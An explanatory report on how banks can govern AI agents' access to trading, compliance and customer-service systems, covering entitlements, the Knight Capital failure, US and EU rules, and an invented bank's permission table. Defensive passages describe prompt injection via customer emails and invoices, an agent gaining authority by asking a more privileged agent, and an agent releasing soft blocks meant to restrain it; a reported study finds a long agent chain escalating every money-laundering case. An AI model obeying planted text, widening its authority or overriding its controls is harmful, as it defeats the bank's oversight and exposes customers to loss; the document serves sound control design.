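# Governing AI agents in banks: access to trading, compliance and customer-service systems

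## How banks control access, and what changes when the user is an agent

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment instruction or an order entry. Banks have long used machine learning to score loan applications and flag suspicious card payments, but those systems return a number or an alert, and a person or an ordinary program then acts on it. An agent can look up a customer, compare transactions and send a refund itself.

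Agents are therefore a new kind of user of a bank's systems, alongside staff and conventional software. Banks have mature controls for staff and conventional software, and much of the debate about agents in banking is about how well those controls work for agents. Some specialists think they are mostly enough. Others want an agent's authority checked afresh at every task and every handover between agents. Still others would rely on human approval, with automated monitoring where people cannot keep up.

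### How an agent reaches a bank's systems

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot access a bank account on its own. The surrounding software provides that access and runs in a loop.

A developer writes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The software gives the model this list and the goal. The model replies with a structured request, for example a call to a tool that lists card payments, with a customer number and a date range. The software forwards the request to the bank's system with a credential (a password, key or digital certificate) that proves which account is making the request. The bank's system checks whether that account may perform the action, then returns the data or rejects the request. The software adds the response to the model's input, and the model produces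 the next request. This repeats until the job is done or the software stops it.

The software around the model can attach the credential to a request, so the model never needs access to it. This protects the credential but doesn't show whether the request is sensible. The bank's system typically checks the account and the action, but it has no access to the goal or to the email that led the model to make the request. A request provoked by a fraudster therefore arrives under the same valid login as a legitimate one.

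Larger jobs often involve an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. Each of these agents may have its own tools and credentials, so one customer instruction can lead to requests to several systems under several logins.

### How banks limit people and programs

The basic unit of access control is the entitlement, a recorded permission for a person or program to perform a given action on a given system. Banks usually bundle entitlements by job role, so a new payments clerk receives all of that role's entitlements on the first day and should lose them when moving to another desk. An entitlement can also have a limit. For example, a clerk may release payments up to one amount, and a supervisor up to a higher one. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs.

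Programs log in to a bank's systems through service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person. The software that posts interest every night has one. These accounts are easy to neglect because they have no user who might resign or forget a password, and there are a great many of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, quotes a vendor's estimate of 96 machine identities for every human one in financial services in *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026). It cautions that such figures vary with the method used.

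Employees change roles and accumulate permissions, so banks periodically review access. A manager receives a list of who can do what and confirms or removes each entry. The review catches, for example, a trader who moved to the settlement team but kept the right to trade. It works only if the list is short enough to read and the entries describe what each holder can actually do.

Some entitlements are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Banks therefore require segregation of duties, which means that no single actor may control every step of a sensitive process. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after breaking this rule. Nick Leeson ran trading at its Singapore futures office and also controlled the settlement desk that should have exposed his losses. The everyday form of the rule is maker-checker, in which one actor prepares a transaction and another approves it.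 Similarly, information barriers stop confidential information in one part of a bank, such as news of a client's planned merger, from reaching another, such as the trading desk.

All of this depends on an audit trail, meaning records from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what, and on whose authority.

Banks divide responsibility for the controls among three lines of defence. The business unit is the first line and owns the risks it takes. Risk and compliance staff are the second line and challenge the business from outside it. Internal audit is the third and tests whether the other two are doing their work. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, applies the same scheme to AI in its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Under the draft, the first line assesses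 the risks and controls of each use of AI, the second may track AI risk across the whole institution, and the third provides independent assurance. The Board also asks that testing and audit stay separate from the teams that build the systems.

Entitlements nearly always allow more than the task requires. A clerk who can open any customer's file has a reason to open perhaps forty in a day, and training, conscience and the prospect of dismissal keep her out of the rest. A nightly batch program may have rights over every account in the bank, which is tolerable because its code is fixed and has been tested. In both cases, something besides the entitlement helps limit what the user does, but it is much less clear what would do this for an agent.

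### What agents change

**Agents choose their own steps as they work.** A reviewer therefore can't reliably predict which permissions an agent will use, or in what order, as they could by reading a conventional program. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them. Some errors may appear only in live use. So a bank that grants an agent five tools has to consider every sequence in which the agent might use them, including ones no designer anticipated.

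Agents choose their own steps, as staff do, but a clerk's role may not suit an agent because it was drawn up for someone who would notice that an instruction was absurd. The Board's June draft told firms to regard AI as "synthetic employees". The final version, published on 15 October 2026, dropped the phrase, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. That version warns that agents do not reason as people do and may read their goals in unexpected ways.

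Agents also make access reviews less reliable. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another passage of the final text on how an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A manager who confirmed an agent's permissions in January may find in June that it is doing quite different work with the same permissions.

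**They read untrusted text.** An agent that handles complaints reads whatever customers write, and one that pays invoices reads whatever suppliers send. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably keep them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in that material, which the agent then treats as an instruction. Conventional software can also treat data as commands, but programmers can usually prevent this by fixing the code. Permissions limit what an agent following planted instructions can reach, though experiments are needed to show how well they do so in practice. They do not by themselves detect the attack, because the agent is using access it legitimately holds.

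**Agents work at machine speed.** Maker-checker depends on the checker having enough time to review each item. If a person needs two minutes to examine a payment properly, they can check 30 an hour. An agent that prepares one every ten seconds produces 360 an hour, enough to occupy twelve checkers. The bank can hire them, slow the agent down, approve small payments automatically or let staff approve payments without examining them. The Financial Stability Board regards real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once their use grows, and suggests that detecting errors may in some cases require another AI system. Trading algorithms have operated faster than people for years, but they follow rules that someone wrote for a narrow purpose, whereas an agent can bring the same speed to work that used to involve a person reading a file.

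**They call other agents.** When an orchestrator asks a second agent to make a payment, the second agent can get its authority through delegation or impersonation. Under delegation, one actor passes part of its authority to another, and the records keep both identities. Under impersonation, one actor works under another's identity, and the records show only that identity. Impersonation is often simpler to build because existing systems already recognise the person's login, but a reviewer checking the audit trail sees that the customer's adviser moved the money and cannot tell that an agent did it.

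Even with both names on record, the bank needs to know the agent's effective authority, which is what it can do once every permission and limit in the chain is applied. One safeguard is attenuation, the rule that authority can shrink but never grow as it is passed on. Without it, an agent with few rights may get around its limits by asking an agent with more rights to act for it.

Segregation of duties also becomes harder to verify. A bank could formally comply by making one agent the maker and another the checker, with separate logins. But if both run on the same model and read the same misleading invoice, they may well make the same mistake, so the second approval adds less protection than a second person's would.

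Security staff in the industry seem aware of the problem. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 33% of respondents named excessive permissions or weak authorisation for agents and tools among their three greatest AI security risks. Leakage of sensitive data was the most common choice, at 61%, while 19% named prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). In another survey, run by the Cloud Security Alliance with the identity-software vendor Strata and not confined to finance, only 18% said they were highly confident that their access systems could manage agents' identities.

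### How widely banks use agents

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that agents are already common in finance, though neither measures banks alone.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The sample had 203 fintechs (technology-led financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions, which included insurers and asset managers as well as banks. Under the Centre's fairly strict definition, an agentic system receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach. 52% of the firms were working with such systems, with 29% piloting them and 23% at the more mature stages that the report calls scaling and transforming.

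The headline is somewhat stronger than the details. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, describes the 52% as "experimenting". Among traditional institutions, 45% were active, and only 32 had gone beyond a pilot in the Centre's breakdown by stage. More than a third of the 352 firms had fewer than 50 employees. The Centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond, and that nobody independently verified their answers.

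The second figure, 62%, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which collected 340 responses between 15 January and 1 March 2026. The respondents were individual professionals, several of whom could work for the same bank, though some accounts treat them as 340 institutions. Only 37% came from banks and credit unions, and the rest included cloud providers and regulators. The Alliance recruited them through its membership network, partner organisations and industry events. Anjuna, a company that sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the report.

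The most important difference between the two surveys is how they define an agent. The Alliance's definition includes simple task-oriented bots, some of which would not meet Cambridge's definition. The Alliance also asked people whether their organisation used agents, and 11% did not know, whereas Cambridge asked firms how far their adoption had progressed. The ten-point gap between the surveys therefore cannot show that adoption rose over the winter, and an average of the two figures would be meaningless. Results also depend heavily on how adoption is worded. In a survey by the chip maker NVIDIA, cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 42% of institutions were "using or assessing" agents, while 21% had put them into production.

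In the Alliance's survey, 63% of respondents whose organisations used agents reported using them for customer service, 41% for fraud detection and monitoring for money laundering, and 20% for trading and investment management. The trading figure includes algorithmic trading, which long predates language models, so it may overstate how many use newer agents to trade. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself, although firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare instructions for execution.

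About 55% of the organisations with agents allowed only limited autonomy, in which AI performs tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% let agents act alone in low-risk situations within set limits, and 5% let them operate independently for critical actions. If all 340 people answered the question, that 5% represents about ten respondents, too few to say much about the industry.

Banks' disclosures about particular systems point the same way. The fullest account is a Financial Stability Board case study of an unnamed large international bank. The bank's staff took three months to build an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and drafts rules to block them. The agent runs continuously, on top of existing systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. Human fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect, which makes this a maker-checker arrangement with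 the agent as the maker. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. Losses might have fallen anyway, and the case study has no comparison that would isolate the agent's effect.

Goldman Sachs has tried agents in software development. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that the bank deployed autonomous AI software engineers across its 12,000 developers in July 2025, but the CNBC article it cites has the word "pilot" in its headline, so the claim of a full deployment is open to some doubt. JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours on their own. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight*, the bank's chief analytics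 officer, Derek Waldron, also said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. Banks publish much larger numbers for AI assistants, such as the 200,000 JPMorgan employees with access to its LLM Suite, but these are not counts of agents, because an assistant that drafts text for an employee may have no power to act.

### An invented bank

Real disclosures say little about which permissions an agent holds, so an invented bank will serve for the worked examples. Northmere Bank takes deposits, makes payments and trades securities. It has five agents:

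- The customer-service agent answers customers' questions and handles their routine requests.
- The payments agent prepares payments that customers and staff have asked for.
- The compliance agent investigates alerts about possible financial crime.
- The trading agent helps the trading desk to analyse markets and prepare orders.
- The orchestrator takes in jobs that need more than one of the others, divides them and hands out the parts.

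## What agents may reach in trading, compliance and customer service

The same permission carries different risks in different parts of a bank. If an agent reads a customer's payment history and gets the answer wrong, it does little harm when explaining a charge but could do a great deal when deciding whether the customer is laundering money. The law also varies by function, and most of it predates AI agents. FINRA (2025), the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, says in its annual oversight report that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and still apply when a firm uses generative AI.

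### Trading

A trading agent could read market prices, news, research and the trading desk's current positions. It could suggest trades, send orders, amend or cancel existing orders, or change the limits on what the desk may trade. Errors are expensive and hard to reverse. Exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow cases of obvious error, so a bank that has bought the wrong shares normally has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

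The most useful precedent is Knight Capital, an American brokerage that lost over $460 million after conventional software caused about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router filled each customer order, the "parent", by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. When orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server, they started the old function. That function had once included a counter that stopped the child orders when the parent was full, but Knight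 had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. From 212 small customer orders it produced over 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning.

Several of Knight's systems checked for erroneous orders, but only before the orders reached the router, where the fault was. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when volumes were high. In one attempt at a fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that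 were working properly, which started the old function on those as well.

When a bank connects an agent to a trading system, the location of a limit therefore matters at least as much as its size. An instruction telling the agent not to exceed $2 million can't stop an order, much as the limit on Knight's account couldn't. An effective limit has to be in the system that sends orders to the market, after the last point where the agent or any other software can change them.

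American law already requires something close to this. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading venue. In a large American bank, that usually means a brokerage subsidiary. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a firm needs controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit;
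- reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- block orders in securities that the firm or customer may not trade;
- restrict trading systems to people and accounts that the firm has approved in advance;
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The firm must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so it cannot leave them to the vendor of its trading agent. It must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

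FINRA has found firms that set these limits at unreasonable levels, exempted certain types of order from them, or raised them during the day without proper approval. Some controls are "soft blocks", which staff can release after a review. An agent with permission to release them could override a control meant to restrain it.

Even a well-placed limit on size or price will not stop a normal-looking order that the agent placed for a bad reason. The most serious such reason is inside information. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information, such as news of a planned merger. If an agent reads about the merger in a document, and it keeps a memory between jobs or shares a searchable index with agents elsewhere in the bank, the news may influence its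 analysis weeks later. An information barrier for an agent therefore has to cover its search tools and memory as well as the original files. The bank can erase an agent's memory, unlike an employee's, but only if it knows where the information went.

In the EU, the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to an agent's order when a person approves it. Those rules are part of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and apply when a computer algorithm automatically sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), treats such orders as algorithmic even if a trader approves each one, because the algorithm has still set the parameter. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition,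 as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. Northmere's trading agent could therefore report that a share looks cheap without triggering the rules. If it prepared an order for 10,000 of those shares at a stated price, the rules would apply even if a trader sent the order.

Firms must test each algorithmic trading strategy before using it and again after any material change. ESMA suggests considering a retest when a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces an outside provider, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change. A firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys, and should be able to suspend them without the provider's consent. This could be difficult for a firm whose agent is built on a hosted model, because the provider may update or withdraw the model on its own schedule.

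### Compliance

A compliance agent could read more about customers than any other agent in the bank, including identity documents, account histories and past investigations. Most of its work would start with alerts from monitoring software, which flags patterns such as a run of cash deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An investigator then gathers the records and either closes the alert or opens a case. An agent could gather the records, recommend an outcome or close the alert itself.

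If an agent wrongly escalates a money-laundering alert, an investigator wastes an hour and an innocent customer may face awkward questions. If it wrongly closes one, the laundering continues and nobody is likely to complain. The bank can reopen a closed alert, but this helps only if something prompts it to look again. The delay also matters, because an American bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting the facts that call for a report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. A bank that lets an agent close alerts would need people to recheck a random sample of the closed alerts, since it may not otherwise discover the errors.

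FINRA's Rule 3310 requires a brokerage to have a written anti-money-laundering programme, approved by senior management and reasonably designed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in this field. Banks have similar duties under the Act itself. Neither set of duties specifies whether a person or a machine must close an alert, but a bank has to be able to defend its programme as a whole.

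Mistakes are more serious in sanctions screening. Screening software compares the names in payments with government lists and produces many near matches, because many people share names and spellings vary. A reviewer decides which matches are real. American sanctions impose strict civil liability, so a bank that releases a payment to a sanctioned person can face a penalty even if it did not know who the person was. The money may also be impossible to recover once it has reached another bank. Holding a payment for a few hours does less damage, though it can still hurt a company trying to pay its staff. It therefore makes sense to let an agent place a temporary hold without approval but leave the release to a person.

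When an American bank suspects a crime such as money laundering, it files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Federal law forbids the bank from telling anyone involved in the transaction about the report. The ban also covers information that would reveal whether a report exists, but not the underlying transactions. The bank can't undo a disclosure, which could warn a criminal to move the money.

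This affects what agents outside the compliance department may read. Suppose a customer asks Northmere's customer-service agent why a transfer is late, and the agent can see a note about a report filed on 3 March. An honest and helpful answer would mention the report, which would break the law. It is safer to keep the note out of everything the agent can read, and to use the same neutral wording for every delayed payment, than to instruct the agent to keep quiet. If the agent talks freely about most accounts but declines to discuss this one, the customer may guess the reason.

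### Customer service

A customer-service agent needs access to balances, transactions and contact details, and it might freeze cards, refund fees, change addresses, add payees or send payments. The bank should first verify the customer's identity without relying on the agent, because a fraudster could persuade a language model that they are genuine. FINRA describes criminals who combine stolen personal details with a compromised or imitated email address to request transfers from a victim's account. It also warns of fake audio and video made with generative AI.

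A separate login system can authenticate the customer and pass the result to the software around the agent. That software then adds the customer number to each request, so the model cannot choose it. If a caller logged in as one customer asks about another's account, the agent may be fooled, but its tools will still return only the first customer's records.

Thefts often begin with a change of payee or contact details. A fraudster who has taken over an account can change the phone number so that security codes go to a new handset, then add a payee and send the money. Each request looks routine. FINRA's recommended practices include reviewing transfer requests that involve third parties the customer has not used before, and checking logins from unfamiliar browsers or locations. EU rules go further for remote electronic payments, generally requiring an authentication code that works only for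 a specific amount and payee, so a code that the customer supplied for one payment cannot authorise another.

If Northmere capped its payments agent only at $500 per payment, the agent could move $180,000 in an hour by sending one payment every ten seconds. The bank also needs a limit on the total, as Knight did.

Payments also differ in how easily a bank can undo them. Customers can dispute card payments, but wire transfers and instant payments are generally final, and recovering the money depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank. If it is not recovered, the law determines who bears the loss.

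The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E govern most electronic transfers from American consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or other means of access within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. Slower reporting raises the maximum to $500. If the consumer still has not reported the first unauthorised transfer 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing it, they can face unlimited liability for transfers made after that and before they report. In a lawsuit over the consumer's liability, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

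Consumers have no liability for erroneous or fraudulent transfers initiated by a bank's employee. Regulation E does not expressly address AI agents, but there seems to be little reason to treat a bank more leniently because its software made the mistake. Ambiguous instructions are more difficult. If a customer types "send Sam the usual" and has two payees called Sam, the bank will want a record of the customer's exact words and the payment details they confirmed.

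Wire transfers come under state commercial law instead, and a customer can bear the loss from a fraudulent order if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A bank whose agent skipped a step in that procedure could lose this protection. Regulation E generally does not cover scams in which the customer is tricked into sending the money, but British banks must reimburse most victims of such scams who paid through the Faster Payments system, up to £85,000 a claim.

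If an agent reads the wrong file, a firm may have to pay to notify customers, even if no money moves. Under amendments to the SEC's Regulation S-P, which larger brokerages had to follow from December 2025, firms need procedures for notifying people whose sensitive information was, or is reasonably likely to have been, accessed or used without authorisation. Banks have comparable duties under federal guidelines. If an agent has access to every customer's file, one successful attack could therefore require a bank to notify a very large number of people. Without a log of which files the agent opened, the bank might have to notify every customer.

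### How much evidence each level of authority needs

A bank that gives an agent access to a tool still has to decide how much the agent may do with it. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of authority: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting autonomously. In trading, an agent at the first level retrieves market data, at the second proposes trades, at the third submits orders that someone has approved, and at the fourth executes trades and adapts them as it goes. For money-laundering alerts, the four levels are retrieving evidence, recommending an outcome, closing or escalating a case with approval, and monitoring and acting alone.

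Han argues that the evidence a bank must keep grows with each step. If an agent only summarises a loan applicant's file, a human lender makes the decision and can explain it. If the agent rejects the applicant, the bank needs to show how it did so, perhaps to an examiner six months later. Han calls any shortfall the verifiability gap:

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence available)

The evidence an auditor requires depends on the authority the agent exercised and the standard the auditor applies. The bank's evidence depends on whether it can trace the decision to the inputs and rules that actually produced it (explainability) and reconstruct the process (reproducibility). If this evidence falls short of what the auditor requires, the bank can keep better records, preserve the system so it can rerun the case, or reduce the agent's authority. In a chain of agents, one missing handover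 record can prevent the bank from reconstructing the whole decision.

Han ran four studies of how reproducibility fails. The first gave the same instructions and 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model over 185 days. The usual decision stayed the same in every case with the second release, but changed in about 9% of cases with the later ones. All the changes were towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". They may well have been improvements, but a bank that had used either of the first two releases could not rely on the later ones to recreate its past decisions.

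The second study kept the model fixed and changed the number of agents. With randomness switched off, a single agent and a chain of ten each gave consistent answers, but their answers matched on only 16 of the 32 cases. When Han allowed randomness and extended the chain to 40 agents, the chain escalated all eight money-laundering cases, although a single agent had cleared some of them. Such a system would send all the work back to the investigators, even though it might look prudent to a compliance department.

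The third study shows that this can happen without a language model. Han refitted a simple credit-scoring model with more data, and 23 of 1,937 decisions changed while its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. One applicant went from a denial to a referral because the score moved by 0.0092. Keeping a copy of the old model was enough to recover the original decision.

In the fourth study, a small language model with randomness switched off perfectly reproduced its decisions and full records on 32 real credit applications. It had approved all 32, including 12 that the conventional credit model had denied. Han uses this result to show that perfect reproducibility does not prove good judgement.

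These studies are small, and most of the multi-agent experiments used models far weaker than those a bank would probably choose. The studies show ways evidence can disappear, but not how often this happens in banks. The central claim is that the evidence a bank retains limits how much authority it can defensibly delegate, and Han leaves that claim for others to test in the field.

The claim is persuasive as a minimum condition. If a bank can't show why its agent moved a customer's money, it may lose a dispute over whether the customer authorised the transfer. But several of the laws above do not follow Han's ladder. An agent that reads a merger file is only assisting, yet the bank needs an exact record of what it read and where the information went. In the EU, algorithmic trading duties can begin when an agent recommends an order, before it can submit one. American law requires banks to keep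 the suspicious activity reports they file, with supporting documents, for five years, but doesn't require them to document a decision not to file, though a sensible bank would do so anyway. The law may therefore require less evidence of the work of an agent that closes cases alone than of one that drafts reports, even though the first has more authority.

Banks also can't get full reproducibility from their staff. No one can rerun a loan officer's decision, so banks rely on the loan file. They could hold agents to a similar standard by recording what the agent read, which tools it called, what the tools returned and who approved the result. Han accepts that a bank can keep these records without the model provider's help. These records would be more reliable than the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may be plausible but inaccurate.

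More importantly, evidence does not limit losses. The SEC reconstructed Knight's failure in detail, down to the server that the technician missed, but the money was still lost. An agent's authority should therefore depend on how much harm it could do before someone stops it, whether the bank could undo that harm, and what the bank could prove afterwards.

### Permissions for Northmere's agents

The table applies this reasoning to the invented bank. "Propose" means the agent prepares an action and the customer or an employee must approve it. "Execute" means the agent acts alone, within limits that the receiving system enforces. "Never" means the bank gives the agent no way to take the action, even if someone approves it.

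| Agent | Read | Propose | Execute | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | The logged-in customer's accounts and contact details | New payees, phone numbers and addresses | Freezing a card, small fee refunds | Authenticating customers, reading compliance files |
| Payments | Payment requests, the payer's balance and saved payees | Payments to other people and businesses | Transfers between a customer's own accounts | Adding payees, releasing held payments |
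| Compliance | Alerts, customer records, past suspicious activity reports | Closing alerts, clearing sanctions matches, filing reports | Escalating alerts, placing temporary holds on payments | Contacting customers, sharing reports with other agents |
| Trading | Market data, the desk's positions, the restricted list | New orders, amendments and cancellations | Simulated trades | Changing limits, releasing blocked orders, reading the watch list or merger files |
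| Orchestrator | Job requests and the status of each part | Jobs that need a new combination of agents | Assigning parts of approved types of job | Reading customer, compliance or merger files; sending payments or orders |

The customer-service agent can freeze a card without approval but needs approval to change a phone number. A mistaken freeze is annoying but easily reversed, whereas a changed number can let a thief receive the customer's security codes. Northmere should therefore ask for confirmation of the change through the old number or another channel it already trusts.

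Cancelling an order isn't always as safe as freezing a card, because the order may be protecting the bank against a loss elsewhere. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders, is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. The trading agent therefore has to propose cancellations rather than make them itself, and staff need a separate way to halt all its orders in the market.

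In the trading row, the restricted list names securities that the desk may not trade, so the agent must be able to check it. The watch list names securities that the compliance department is monitoring quietly, often because the bank holds confidential information about the company, and seeing a name there could reveal that such information exists.

The compliance agent can read past suspicious activity reports because a customer's fourth odd transfer is more suspicious if the bank has already reported the first three. Because the agent has such wide access, it has very few ways to send information out.

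The orchestrator, which directs the other agents, can read the least. Its jobs come from every part of the bank, so if it could open the files behind them, it might carry information across an information barrier. It needs to know only whether each part of a job is finished, waiting or refused. The compliance agent tells it less, confirming only that it has received the request.

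## What US supervisors expect

Several US regulators each oversee part of what Northmere's agents do. If the bank has a national charter, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines it and the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures the bank's deposits and is also the main federal supervisor of many state-chartered banks. If Northmere trades securities through a brokerage subsidiary, the SEC and FINRA oversee that firm.

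Almost everything federal bank supervisors have published specifically on AI agents is guidance, which explains how an agency thinks about a risk but doesn't have the force of law. The banking agencies wrote this principle into their own regulations in 2021. Statutes and regulations, however, are binding, and a bank that breaks them can face penalties.

Guidance still affects banks because it shapes the questions examiners ask. An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal finding that the bank has to correct. The OCC and FDIC tightened the standard for these findings on 2 November 2026. According to *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a guide for banks from the law firm Crowell & Moring, an MRA now requires either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk.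 A departure from guidance is not enough to justify one. The Federal Reserve addressed its own examiners' findings in a separate statement.

### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the main US guidance on banks' models, which the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued in 2011. The new guidance is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on the subject, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

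The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without applying such theories. The guidance covers model development, testing, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as vendor products. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets and state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

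The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC bulletin contains no further explanation. The agencies did not claim that agents pose little risk, or that the principles of testing and validation do not work for them. The law firm Steptoe notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the agencies still expected banks' existing risk management to inform their controls on the excluded systems.

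Because of this exclusion, the guidance does not cover Northmere's compliance agent, which reads money-laundering alerts and recommends closing them. If the monitoring software that produces those alerts uses a statistical model to score transactions, the guidance does cover that model. The difference is odd, because the agent's mistakes could be just as serious.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites comments but creates no duties. In June the agencies still planned to issue it, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, but they do not appear to have done so by the end of November.

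The FDIC has published a separate request about its IT examinations of banks. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the request mentions agentic AI among the emerging technologies behind new threats. The FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments, and does not want to deter banks from useful technology.

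Banks' other duties still apply even though there is no agent-specific guidance. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to deal with the risks even if the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance.

### What examiners ask

Examiners began asking about AI well before the OCC published anything on agents. In June, CNA carried a Reuters report that the OCC and Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The questions covered vendors, client data, human oversight and "kill switches" that shut a system down. Supervisors also asked whether AI tools could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Inference is harder to control with entitlements than direct access, because a customer's regular payments to a clinic,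 for example, may reveal an illness that the bank has never recorded.

By October the questions were more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, describes all three federal banking agencies asking what limits banks place on agents, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, who approves and monitors agents' actions, and whether the bank can trace their decisions. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the agencies did not comment on the record, so the reports are better evidence of what examiners ask about than of how consistently they ask.

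### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown describes it in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) as the first AI-specific supervisory framework from a federal bank regulator. Following an executive order that renamed AI for official purposes, the bulletin uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, including simple chatbots. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

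The framework focuses on the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It has sixteen components, most of them familiar areas of bank control such as privacy, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC groups them under six pillars:

- Purpose concerns what the agent may do.
- Risk concerns the consequences if its output or action is wrong.
- Control concerns how the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions.
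- Oversight concerns who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience concerns how the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures.
- Assurance concerns the evidence that the controls still work.

The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It lists things banks "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For instance, a mistaken payment by an agent is still an operational risk, and a misleading message to a borrower is still a compliance risk.

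**Permitted use and scope drift.** The OCC suggests that a bank record an agent's purpose before deployment and again after any material change. The record may cover what the agent is and is not meant to do, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can access, and when a person must step in. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested". For example, Northmere could test a rule that the customer-service agent may refund at most $25 a month to the logged-in customer, but could not easily test an instruction to "refund fees where appropriate".

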